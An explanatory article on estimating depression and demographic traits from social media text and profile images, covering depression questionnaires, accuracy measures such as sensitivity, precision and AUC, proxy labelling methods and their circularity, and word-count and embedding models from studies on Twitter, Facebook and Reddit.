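# Inferring depression and demographic traits from social media posts and profile images

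## What is being inferred, from what material, and how accuracy is scored

Software can estimate from a person's social media account whether they are depressed, as well as their age, gender and ethnicity. The depression estimate comes mostly from the text of posts and sometimes from pictures. Estimating the other traits without asking users is called demographic inference. Researchers often want both, because comparing depression rates across groups requires knowing which group each user belongs to. Women, for example, have depression about twice as often as men, but Twitter (now X), the platform researchers studied most in the field's early years, did not supply users' gender.

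Public health agencies had reasons to be interested in inferring depression from social media. According to the World Health Organization's overview page *Depression*, 280 million people had the condition in 2019, and more than three-quarters of people with mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries get no treatment. Clinic records omit people who never reach a clinic. Surveys can reach some of them, but take time and money. Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019), in *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*, add that a survey catches each person at a single moment, often not near the start of the illness. By contrast, people post on social media every day without a researcher prompting them.

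Munmun De Choudhury and colleagues at Microsoft Research argued for using social media posts to study depression in two papers. In *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013) argued that the main American telephone survey measured depression only every few years and too coarsely to follow changes. They trained a model to label single tweets, then counted the labels by day, city and state. They hoped the counts might prompt a health agency to investigate a problem sooner, but said the method should not replace surveys or diagnosis. Later that year, in *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) tried to identify individual users before their depression began.

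The field grew quickly, from eight studies in 2013 to 19 in 2017, by the count of Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020) in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*. About half of the 75 studies they found from 2013 to 2018 dealt with depression. Researchers also began to share labelled data. Nine of the 75 studies took their labels from earlier research or from shared tasks, contests in which several teams build models for the same dataset. One much-used collection came from MyPersonality, a Facebook application whose users filled in a personality questionnaire and shared their status updates.

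### What "depression" refers to

Clinicians usually diagnose depression when a person has had at least five symptoms most of the time for at least a fortnight and the symptoms impair daily life (Malhi, Bell and colleagues, 2026, *Depression*, a review in The Lancet). The principal symptoms are low mood and loss of pleasure. The diagnosis covers the whole course of the illness, which can last a lifetime, while an episode is one acute period within it. Outside clinics, most episodes remit after two to six months. About one adult in 15 has depression in a given year and about one in five has it at some point in life, so counting users who have ever had depression, rather than those who had it in a given year, can triple the total.

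Studies of social media seldom involve a clinician. The reference standard for diagnosing depression in research is an interview by a trained diagnostician, but interviews are expensive, so researchers mostly use questionnaires, three of which recur in this literature.

The PHQ-9 has nine questions about the past two weeks, one for each symptom of depression in the American diagnostic manual. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals range from 0 to 27. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20, and a score of 10 became the common cut-off for further assessment. The second edition of the Beck Depression Inventory has 21 items, also scored from 0 to 3. In *Testing Mechanisms of Change for Text Message–Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, totals below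 14 indicate minimal or no symptoms, and totals of 29 or more indicate severe symptoms.

The CES-D (Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale), designed for research on the general population, has 20 items about the past week and is scored from 0 to 60. *Examining the overlap between tinnitus and depression questionnaires* reports the convention that a score above 16 indicates depression, but researchers have disagreed about this threshold because it produces many false alarms. The two Microsoft papers drew on the same paid online survey but used different cut-offs, 22 for classifying people as depressed and 30 for selecting people whose posts counted as "depression-indicative", so a respondent who scored 25 could count as depressed in one paper and be excluded from the other.

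A high score on a depression questionnaire is weaker evidence of depression than a diagnosis. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, point out that a questionnaire cannot distinguish symptoms of major depression from the same symptoms with another medical or psychological cause. A recently bereaved person may score 12 on the PHQ-9 without having a depressive disorder, so Kroenke and colleagues expected a clinician to rule out normal bereavement before diagnosing one.

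The instruments also identify different people as depressed. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* compares the PHQ-9 with a structured interview in a survey of 4,483 German adults. The questionnaire classified 2.7% of them as having a current depressive syndrome and the interview classified 3.9%, but only 1.5% were cases by both. *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017) compares seven common scales and reports a lack of overlap among their items. Fried, Flake and Robinaugh, in *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement*, argue that evidence for the validity and reliability of depression measures is limited in general.

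Some studies instead measure a lasting tendency to feel low. *Towards Assessing Changes in Degree of Depression through Facebook* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2014) used the MyPersonality data, in which users rated from 1 to 5 how accurately short phrases described them. Seven of the phrases make up the depression part of neuroticism, the personality trait of being prone to distress. They include "dislike myself" and, scored in reverse, "seldom feel blue". None of them refers to the last two weeks or any other period. Someone who recovered from an episode last spring could, without contradiction, have a lifetime diagnosis, a PHQ-9 score of 3 today and a high score on this scale.

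Guntuku and colleagues used two of these meanings in one paper. They had Beck scores for 887 Twitter users. For another 4,132 users without questionnaire scores, they estimated a tendency score from each user's tweets, using a language model built on the MyPersonality data. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that most papers imply major depressive disorder but rarely define it, so readers often cannot tell which meaning a study uses.

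### What goes in and what comes out

Text is the main input. Of the 75 studies in the 2020 review, 68 used language in some form: counts of words and short phrases, the share of pronouns such as "I" and "me", emotional vocabulary, or the topics a user writes about. About half also used behaviour.

De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, for example, used posting times to define a daily "insomnia index", the normalised difference between the number of posts a user made at night (9 pm to 6 am) and during the day, because people with depression tend to be more active in the evening and at night. They also measured the user's network, including the numbers of followers and accounts followed, and how often the user replied to people who had written to them. Someone withdrawing from others might reply less, even if the wording of their remaining posts looks ordinary.

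An account's username or displayed name can hint at gender and ethnicity, and its short biography may state an age, occupation or diagnosis. De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz matched first names against census records, lists of baby names and public Facebook profiles, and could classify about 65% of users as men or women this way. Only eight of the 75 studies used pictures. Guntuku and colleagues analysed colours, photographic quality and recognisable objects in both posted photographs and profile pictures, and also analysed faces in the profile pictures.

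The output for depression is usually yes or no. Of the 75 studies, 63 framed the task as a choice between two categories, and only six predicted a numerical score such as severity. For demographics, the output is an age in years or an age band, a gender category (usually man or woman), and an ethnicity category from a fixed list. Eleven of the studies also used demographic traits as inputs to their mental health models. In some cases the researchers had inferred those traits by computer, so a wrong guess about someone's gender could change the estimate of their depression.

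### Judging a post, a person or a population

In post-level inference, a model judges a single post. Of the 75 studies, 25 worked with posts, singly or in aggregate, and then treated the result as a proxy for the author's state. This step is unreliable because people without depression write miserable posts on bad days, and one of Microsoft's examples from the depressed group is by someone happy to have a job again.

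User-level inference uses a person's posting history to assign that person a single label or score. *Predicting Depression via Social Media* used a year of posts per person. This was the more common aim, in 47 of the 75 studies. Because the result is tied to an account, an error harms a particular person, and a correct result may also harm them if it reaches an employer or an insurer.

De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz presented labeling posts rather than people as a way to protect privacy. That protection is weaker than it sounds, because in the same paper they also use the labels on each user's posts to calculate a daily depression index for that user.

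The third use is estimating a rate for a population, such as the share of a state's adults who are depressed, or at least whether that share is rising. Individual mistakes matter less here if the error rates stay constant. If a model wrongly flags the same proportion of healthy users every month and misses the same proportion of depressed ones, its monthly total will be wrong but will still rise and fall with the true rate. A model too inaccurate to assess any one user's health could therefore still help compare this winter with last. But even accurate judgements about individuals will not give a national rate if the users differ from the national population. When the Microsoft team was writing, only about 8% of American adults who were online used Twitter.

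### How researchers score accuracy

Imagine 100 users, 20 of them depressed by whatever measure the researchers have chosen. A model flags 22 of the 100.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed users whom the model flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of users without depression whom it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. A flagged user would probably care most about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged users who are depressed, here 14 of 22, or 64%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 86%, which is only six percentage points above what a model would score by flagging nobody.

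Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". They often combine the two in F1, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (0.70 × 0.64) / (0.70 + 0.64) = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everyone (in this example that would give 0.33). But F1 also depends on the proportion of depressed people in the test set. If the same model, with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, were tested on 50 depressed and 50 non-depressed users, its F1 would rise to 0.78. Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of depressed people than the public does, so precision and F1 tend to be lower in ordinary use.

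Chancellor and De Choudhury report that studies in this field very rarely give sensitivity, specificity or predictive values under those names. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision for positive predictive value, so the main gap is specificity. Without it, or enough raw counts to work it out, readers can't calculate how many false alarms a model would raise in a population where depression is less common.

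Most models first give each user a score, then apply a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank users before the cut-off is applied. Pairing each of the 20 depressed users with each of the 80 others makes 1,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the depressed user has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.8 would mean that the model ranked 1,280 pairs correctly, but it would not show where to put the cut-off or how many flagged users were depressed.

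For models that predict severity, researchers report the correlation, r, between predicted and measured scores. Schwartz and colleagues reached 0.386 on 1,000 Facebook users held out of the training data. They called this modest, but noted that psychologists often regard anything above 0.3 as a strong link between a behaviour and a psychological outcome. The square of 0.386 is about 0.15, so the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in scores between people. The typical error is still about 92% of what it would be if the researchers had guessed the average score for everyone. The predictions are therefore accurate enough to find patterns across thousands of users, but they are weak evidence about any one person.

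The PHQ-9 shows that these measures can differ widely for the same test. Kroenke and colleagues compared it with interviews by mental health professionals in 580 primary care patients, 41 of whom had major depression. At a cut-off of 10, sensitivity and specificity were both 88%. The AUC was 0.95, which is very good for nine questions. But only 36 of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more had major depression, a positive predictive value of 35%. The interviewers had diagnosed 34 of the other 67 with a lesser depressive disorder. If any depressive disorder counts as a correct hit, the same answers give a higher positive predictive value, 68%, but a lower sensitivity, 66%.

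## How researchers decide which users count as depressed

To train or test a model, researchers need users already labelled as depressed or not depressed. Most use a proxy label, a stand-in for diagnosis that they usually take from the posts themselves. Di Cara (2023), in *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, reviewed 119 datasets labelled for depression and other conditions, and only 16 used any information from outside Twitter. A model learns to find whatever the label marks, which may not be depression.

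### Labels taken from what users post

The most common label in recent depression datasets is a public statement of diagnosis. Researchers search for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression", label the users who posted them as depressed, and download their posting histories. This takes few resources and can produce datasets of hundreds of thousands of users, but Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* that nobody can check whether the statements are true. The method misses people who keep a diagnosis private. It also misses people with undiagnosed depression, whom early detection is supposed to reach.

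A diagnosis may also be out of date. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) re-examined a much-reused Twitter dataset from a 2015 contest, in which 477 users had stated a diagnosis of depression and experts had removed any statements that were not genuine. One of the two researchers read up to 30 tweets per user from each of three periods, choosing those that most increased a model's estimate that the user was depressed. At least some evidence of depression appeared for 76% of the labelled users in 2012–2015, 45% in 2015–2018 and 39% in 2018–2021. Part of the fall may come from the coding rules, since an explicit statement of diagnosis automatically counted as strong evidence and these users had made theirs by 2015. Two other annotators reread some of the cases, and agreement was only fair to moderate (0.44 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *RSDD-Time* (2018)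 partly addresses the problem of outdated diagnoses by recording how recent each of 598 self-reported diagnoses of depression was and whether the condition was still current.

People who announce a diagnosis also differ from other people with depression. Harrigian and Dredze found that those who announced one posted unusually openly about sex, family conflict and drug use. The depressed group also included disproportionately many fan accounts for celebrities such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, while daily horoscopes were unusually common in the comparison group. A model can use any of these differences to tell the groups apart, and the researchers conclude that the task partly becomes topic classification.

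Keyword labels are looser still. Di Cara's examples include a rule that counted users who had written "depress" more than five times in two weeks, after which a clinical psychologist reviewed their timelines. Another rule required only one use of the word "depression" and no review. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it includes campaigners, students and people commenting on a celebrity's illness, and misses people who describe sleeplessness and despair without using the word.

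Other researchers count people as ill because they post in a support forum, such as Reddit's depression community, or follow an account about a condition. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) note in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* that clinicians, charities and carers do these things too. This method also misses people who are ill but don't use such forums or accounts.

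### Labels from people who read the posts

Annotators can judge posts one by one. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist read 1,484 Reddit posts, marked sentences that supported or contradicted each of the nine symptoms in the American diagnostic manual, and wrote a short reason for each decision. Three clinical experts had already labelled the same material for an earlier dataset. Expert labelling is expensive, so these datasets tend to be small. Annotators also see only what users choose to write, so they would miss severe depression in someone who posts only about football.

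In two of the studies Di Cara reviewed, annotators told the researchers that single posts are hard to judge without the posts around them. Some teams drop the hard cases. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) starts from 40,191 tweets that experts had rated for depression, but uses only 1,566 depressed and 1,566 non-depressed tweets, all with annotator confidence above 0.95. A model will score higher on that set than on ordinary, ambiguous tweets.

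Newer datasets often combine methods. *CNSocialDepress* (2025) contains 116 users of the Chinese platform Weibo who had disclosed a clinical diagnosis and 117 who had not. Four researchers with expertise in psychology marked passages in their posts. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a review, lists labelling guided by language models alongside expert annotation and self-disclosure. This reduces the amount people have to read, but it relies on the same posts a human annotator would use and adds no information about the person who wrote them.

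### Labels from questionnaires and medical records

Asking users to fill in a questionnaire and share their account reaches people with no diagnosis and people who never mention their mood online. It leaves out those who refuse, and Bucur and colleagues report that refusals keep these samples small. Shani and Stade (2025) warn in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* that answers can also be flawed, because some respondents lack insight into their condition or tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Shani and Stade still prefer a well-tested questionnaire to a self-declared diagnosis.

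Medical records supply a clinician's diagnosis and its date. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues obtained the records and Facebook posts of 683 consenting patients at an urban emergency department, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. Because they knew the dates, they could restrict the model to posts written before the diagnosis was first recorded. But they would have counted a patient whose depression no doctor had noticed among the 569 without depression. A recorded diagnosis also does not always meet the standard of a structured interview, according to a news release about the study on Medical Xpress.

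Clinically confirmed diagnoses are rarer still. For *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) collected 3.4 million Facebook messages from only 223 people, some with mood disorders, some with schizophrenia or related conditions and some healthy. Such studies need a hospital partner, clinical staff and patients' consent to link their data.

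### Who counts as not depressed

Researchers also have to label the comparison group, and they usually put less work into it. Some draw users at random. Di Cara found that others search for a neutral phrase such as "today is my birthday", or take whoever did not match the search for depressed users. If depression were as common among Twitter users as among adults generally (one in 15 in a given year), the 872 comparison users in the 2015 contest data would have included about 58 people with it. Harrigian and Dredze checked tweets from the original period for 83 of the comparison users and found strong evidence of depression in three and weaker signs in another 12.

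A few mislabelled controls make the groups more alike, which probably makes a model look slightly worse than it is. A model can look much better than it is if the groups also differ in ways unrelated to depression.

### Circularity

If researchers pick the depressed group because its members write about depression, and the comparison group because its members don't, a model can score well just by detecting that writing. Researchers can delete the phrases they searched for, but Di Cara found that papers rarely make clear whether they did. Even deleting them may not be enough, since someone who tweets about a diagnosis may well tweet about therapy later.

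In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) measured the size of the problem by labelling the same people in two ways. They recruited 1,450 Twitter users, nearly all through an online work platform that paid €2.50 each. They excluded 99 who failed an attention check and 345 who had tweeted on fewer than five days or mostly in languages other than English. The remaining 1,006 completed nine questionnaires. One was the Zung scale for depression, and the others covered generalised anxiety, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, eating disorders, alcohol abuse, impulsivity, apathy and schizotypy (a tendency towards unusual perceptions and beliefs that resembles mild psychosis).

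The team collected each user's tweets, retweets and likes from the previous year. They counted words with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that sorts about 6,400 words and word stems into categories such as negative emotion. They then trained a regression model to predict depression scores from these counts in 70% of the users and tested it on the other 30%.

Predictions from the text correlated with measured depression at 0.16, explaining 2.5% of the variance. Predictions from age and gender alone did slightly better, at 0.20, and adding the text raised the correlation only to 0.22.

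The team then compared the two labels, this time asking for a yes or no. By questionnaire, a user was depressed if they scored above 50 on the Zung scale. By keyword, a user was depressed if any post from the year contained a word beginning "depress", which was true of 44% of them. Before training, the team removed every day on which a user had written such a word. The word counts and the type of model were the same for both labels:

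| How the researchers defined depression | AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zung questionnaire score above 50 | 0.57 | 57% | 52% | 63% |
| At least one post containing "depress…" | 0.83 | 84% | 77% | 89% |

The model in the second row had learned to recognise people who mention depression at some point in a year. Only half of those people met the questionnaire's cut-off, hardly more than the somewhat over 40% of all participants implied by the paper's accuracy figures. They did have higher depression scores on average, so the keyword label carried some information about depression, but far less than an AUC of 0.83 would suggest. A paper that reported only the second row would therefore make the model look like a fairly good detector of depression.

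Circularity may not explain the whole gap. Nearly half the sample scored above the cut-off, so many people with almost identical scores fell on opposite sides of it, and no model could classify them reliably. But the model that predicted the full range of scores used no cut-off and was also weak.

Kelley and colleagues had about 1,170 posts per user, against about 4,530 in the Microsoft study that tried to identify users before their depression began. When they kept only the 476 users who had written the most, to match Microsoft's sample size, accuracy reached 59%, compared with Microsoft's 68% from a similar set of features. Their simulations indicated that a sample of their size would have picked up a correlation twice as large. On Facebook, with a more capable language model, *Head versus heart* reports a correlation of 0.31 between language and depression scores, where age and gender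 alone gave 0.25. A correlation of 0.16 is therefore roughly what word counts from an ordinary Twitter account can give when the label comes from somewhere other than the tweets, and not a ceiling for social media text in general.

The same circularity can arise without social media. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) concerns language models that estimate a person's depression score from their answers in the depression assessment itself. Such a model can do well by repeating what the person told the assessor.

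### Depression or distress in general?

Kelley and colleagues also tested whether their depression model was specific to depression by applying it, without retraining, to scores from the other eight of their nine questionnaires. It predicted generalised anxiety (correlation 0.21) and schizotypy (0.19) slightly better than depression, and social anxiety equally well (0.16). The correlations for eating disorders, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and apathy were between 0.11 and 0.12. The model did not usefully predict alcohol abuse or impulsivity.

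Heavy use of "I" and "me" is perhaps the best-known linguistic sign of depression, but it also appears in other conditions. When one team trained a separate set of models for each condition, 66% of the depression models used these pronouns, compared with at least 96% of those for generalised anxiety, eating disorders and schizotypy. This overlap is partly expected, because the conditions often occur together and scores on all nine questionnaires were positively correlated. Most studies would not reveal it because they compare depressed users only with healthy ones. A model built that way might flag an anxious person as depressed, and a clinician who received the flag would not know which condition to treat.

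### Testing proxy labels on patients

Ernala and colleagues tested models trained on proxy labels on people whose diagnoses clinicians had established. They studied schizophrenia, so the figures do not carry over to depression, but the proxy labels were of the same types as those used for depression. The team gathered 861 Twitter users who followed a schizophrenia charity and 412 who had stated a diagnosis. For a third group, two psychiatrists read each user's statement with the ten posts before and after it, and kept 153 users whose statements they judged genuine. Each group had its own comparison users, matched on language and on numbers of posts, followers and accounts followed. A fourth dataset came from 88 patients and 55 healthy volunteers who shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. The team set aside 20 of the patients and nine of the volunteers to test all four models.

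| Who counted as having schizophrenia in training | AUC on the same kind of users | AUC on the 29 clinically assessed people |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a charity's account | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Users who stated a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Users whose statements psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The follower model scored best on its own data but worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 is far below chance, which means it mostly ranked healthy people above patients. It flagged five of the nine healthy volunteers and only two of the 20 patients. It treated words such as "mental" and "illness" as signs of schizophrenia, so it flagged a healthy volunteer who had posted about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes. Many patients hardly mentioned their condition. The model trained on psychiatrist-checked statements missed one patient who wrote mostly about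 travel and hobbies.

The collapse may have causes other than bad labels. The test included only 29 people, so classifying a few of them differently would change the figures considerably. The proxy groups' posts all came from Twitter, whereas 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook, often from private accounts. Only the patient model had been trained on such posts. Ernala and colleagues argued that language on the two platforms was equivalent because its measured similarity was 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the volunteers. They later took a similarity of 0.91 between followers and patients as a sign that those two groups differed. Although they computed the two figures somewhat differently, it is hard to accept 0.84 as equivalence and 0.91 as a difference. The experiment shows that models trained on proxy labels can fail badly in a clinic, but not how much of the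 failure is due to the labels.

The review *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders* similarly notes that, of the studies it covered, the two with clinical diagnoses reported the most conservative results.

### What proxy labels are good for

The case for proxy labels is mostly practical. Ernala and colleagues criticize them but grant that they scale easily and require little effort from researchers, clinicians or patients. Hospitals often cannot share clinical data, so a proxy dataset may be the only one on which different teams can compare their models. The labels also have some validity. Harrigian and Dredze stress that most users who had stated a diagnosis showed clear signs of depression around that time. Having psychiatrists check the statements also helped in the schizophrenia test, although the resulting model still did no better than guessing.

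Proxies such as public statements of diagnosis are easiest to justify when researchers are studying disclosure itself. To learn how people announce a diagnosis, look for support or respond to stigma, researchers need people who do those things in public, and a search for statements of diagnosis finds them. Such proxies are much harder to justify when the aim is to detect depression in people who have said nothing about it. A larger sample doesn't help, because it still contains only people who have announced a diagnosis.

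Shani and Stade accept that many teams will go on using proxies and suggest checking them against a clinical measure in at least a subsample to see how many of the labelled users are depressed. Researchers can also use long-running health studies, which already survey their members. In a British birth cohort, 656 participants from two generations agreed to let researchers collect their Twitter data, and *Longitudinal reliability of Twitter sentiment for measuring mental health and well-being* links the data to two surveys from 2020 that measured depression, anxiety and well-being. Repeated surveys also let researchers check whether a model that worked in spring still works in summer, which they can't do with a single statement of diagnosis.

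## Estimating depression from the text of posts

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate whether a user named Ana is depressed. Ana has posted several hundred times in the past year, including "I can't sleep again and I hate how tired I am." The researcher downloads her posts, cleans them, turns them into numbers and feeds these into a model, which returns a score.

Platforms differ in how much text researchers can download. Twitter released at most 3,200 tweets per person to Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017) for *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*. Eichstaedt and colleagues used a Facebook app that retrieved posts going back as far as six years. Researchers then clean the text by splitting it into words and deciding how to handle emojis, links and reposts. Reposts matter because someone else wrote them. For example, some of the cheerful words that Reece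 and colleagues found among healthy users, such as "win" and "free", came from advertisements those users had retweeted.

Some people write too little for a model to estimate whether they are depressed. Eichstaedt and colleagues required at least 500 words from before the diagnosis. Of 176 patients with a recorded diagnosis of depression and some Facebook text, 114 had written that much, and 49 had written nothing before they were diagnosed. The model therefore could not give an estimate for about a third of these patients.

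### Turning words into numbers

The simplest features are counts of words on fixed lists. LIWC, a dictionary of psychological word categories, counts three of the 11 words in Ana's post, or 27%, as first-person singular pronouns. It also counts "hate" as negative emotion and "tired" as a health word. It would count "hate" as negative emotion in "I hate coriander" too, and because its sadness list includes "lost", a post about lost keys would score as slightly sad.

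An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, such as the two-word "can't sleep", and using n-grams requires no dictionary. Eichstaedt and colleagues kept the 5,381 words and two-word phrases that at least a fifth of their patients had used. They also built 200 topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear in the same posts. One topic included "tears", "cry" and "pain", and another "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". A model given only the topics had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.69 for one that also had the words and phrases.

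Word counts lose most of the context. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole post, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Awake until dawn, same as yesterday" should get numbers similar to those for Ana's post, although the two share no words. Most current embeddings come from transformers, neural networks that interpret each word using the words around it and can therefore distinguish "I'm sad" from "I'm not sad". *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) used MentalRoBERTa, a transformer with extra training on 13.6 million sentences from Reddit mental health forums, to turn each post into 768 numbers. Chiu left the network unchanged and trained a small classifier on the network's output. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the network itself is trained further on labelled posts.

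A large language model can be used without either step. The researcher writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language such as "State whether this post expresses hopelessness", and the model generates a written answer.

### An example with invented weights

Eichstaedt and colleagues used logistic regression, a type of model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. All the numbers below are invented. The third column gives Ana's distance from the average user in standard deviations, a measure of how much users typically differ.

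| Share of Ana's words | Ana / average | Distance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 8% / 5% | +1.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| Negative emotion | 3% / 2% | +1.0 | 0.4 | +0.40 |
| Work and study | 1% / 2% | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.30 |

The model also has a constant, here −1.6, which gives a user who is average on all three features a probability of 17%. Ana's total is −1.6 + 0.75 + 0.40 + 0.30 = −0.15, and so:

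probability of depression = 1 / (1 + e^0.15) = 0.46

The model flags Ana at a cut-off of 0.4 but not at 0.5. If she used "I" only as often as the average user, her estimated probability of depression would fall by 17 percentage points, to 29%. Her frequent use of "I" might only mean that she writes her posts like a diary.

In a real model, the computer calculates the weights that best fit the labels. Eichstaedt and colleagues had about 5,600 features and only 683 patients, so an unrestricted model could have memorised the patients. They therefore added a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones.

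### From many posts to one score

The example pools all of Ana's words before counting them, which discards the order in which she wrote them. De Choudhury and colleagues kept some of that order by calculating measures such as pronoun use for every day of a year. They then summarised each measure with four numbers: its mean, its variance, its entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and its "momentum", which compares each day with the week before. With age, gender, education and income, this came to 188 numbers per user.

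Chiu instead averages the embeddings of all the posts seen so far. An average is stable, but it dilutes rare and serious posts, so one message about wanting to die hardly changes the average of 400 others. A rule based on the single worst post can wrongly flag people without depression who had a bad day. Some newer systems search the user's history for posts relevant to each symptom on a questionnaire, score the symptoms and add up the scores.

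### Posts written before a diagnosis

De Choudhury and colleagues wanted to identify people before their depression began. Of the 1,583 people who completed their survey, 637 shared a Twitter account. The team removed careless respondents and those whose depression had started outside the study's dates, which left 476 people, 171 of whom scored above the cut-off on the CES-D questionnaire. The team trained a separate model on each kind of feature and tested it on users held out of training.

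| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always answering "not depressed") | 64% |
| Age, gender, education, income | 51% |
| Posting activity | 55% |
| Social network | 61% |
| Emotion | 64% |
| Linguistic style, such as pronouns and articles | 68% |
| Words about depression and names of antidepressants | 69% |
| Everything, condensed to remove overlap | 72% |

A model using only the vocabulary of depression did nearly as well as the full model, which used all the features. The full model had a sensitivity of 63% and a positive predictive value of 74%.

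It is less clear whether the model predicted depression in advance. Reece and colleagues point out that the depressed users had to have had at least two episodes within the year, so some of the posts may date from an earlier episode or from after a diagnosis. Words such as "diagnosis" and "psychotherapy" contributed to the model's predictions, which suggests that some users were already in treatment. The comparison group is also odd because, by the paper's account, all 476 users had reported a recent diagnosis. The 305 "non-depressed" users were therefore apparently people with few current symptoms, not people who had never been ill.

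Reece and colleagues used only tweets from before the first diagnosis. Their 105 depressed users reported the date of a clinical diagnosis and scored at least 22 on the CES-D, and 99 others reported no history of depression. They treated each day a user tweeted as a separate case, 74,990 in all. Sensitivity was 52%, specificity 96% and positive predictive value 85%. In pooled studies of general practitioners who diagnosed without a questionnaire, the positive predictive value was 42%. Reece and colleagues concluded that their method was more accurate than trained health professionals, although they called the comparison informal.

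That conclusion is hard to accept, because the team randomly assigned 70% of the days, rather than the people, to training. Each user contributed about 370 days on average, so nearly everyone in the test data was also in the training data, and the model could score well by recognising individuals. Its second most important feature was the average number of words per tweet, a habit that would help identify a person. The most important feature, the happiness of the vocabulary, differed between the groups by only about 0.14 on a nine-point scale.

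Another of their analyses avoids part of this problem because it uses a hidden Markov model, which sorts days into two underlying states without using the labels. The depressed group's probability of being in the sadder state rose markedly about three months before diagnosis and began to fall three to four months after it. This is a plausible average course of illness, but it doesn't show that the method could pick out one person in advance.

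Eichstaedt and colleagues trained and tested their model on different patients. They matched each of their 114 depressed patients with five patients who had no recorded diagnosis, and used posts from the same period for all six. The model identified the depressed patients with an AUC of 0.69. Among 307 patients who had posted regularly, the AUC was 0.72 using posts from the six months before the diagnosis, but only 0.62 when the posts ended three months before it.

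The paper describes this as roughly equal to screening questionnaires, but the questionnaire results came from a separate study of 1,551 older Americans, while the Facebook patients were 30 on average. Both methods were also judged against medical records, which miss many cases and so make even a good test look poor. The PHQ-9 had an AUC of 0.95 when judged against clinical interviews.

The three studies' findings on posting behaviour were less consistent than their findings on language. De Choudhury and colleagues found that depressed users posted 38% less than others, whereas Eichstaedt and colleagues found that they wrote a median of 1,424 more words a year. Reece and colleagues found no useful difference in how often people tweeted, but the depressed group wrote longer tweets. Posting at night was a sign of depression in De Choudhury and colleagues' study, but the timing of posts was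 a poor predictor in Eichstaedt and colleagues' Facebook study, with an AUC of 0.54.

### What pronouns and negative words may reflect

In the Microsoft study, depressed users used 68% more first-person pronouns and 71% fewer third-person pronouns than the others. After adjusting for age, gender and race, Eichstaedt and colleagues found that "I", "me" and "my" on Facebook were more strongly associated with later depression than any other LIWC category.

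The usual explanation is that depression turns attention inward. Many people with depression ruminate on their own failings and worries, which gives them more reason to write "I" than "she" or "they". De Choudhury and colleagues also interpret the low use of third-person pronouns as a sign of distance from other people. But neither study measured rumination. Eichstaedt and colleagues found one topic that resembled it, with words such as "mind" and "alot", but its association with depression was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of topics tested.

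The pronoun effect is also small. A meta-analysis cited by Eichstaedt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13, which explains less than 2% of the variance, and the effect does not hold equally across ethnic groups. People also write "I" for other reasons, such as to describe a holiday or a broken leg.

Negative emotion words seem closer to a symptom, since low mood is part of the definition of depression. But the category mixes sadness with other feelings, and its most frequent words in the Facebook data were "smh" (shaking my head), a swear word and "hate", which suggest irritation more than sadness. The topics separated these feelings better, with separate topics for crying, missing somebody and hostility. All three were more common in the posts of patients later diagnosed with depression.

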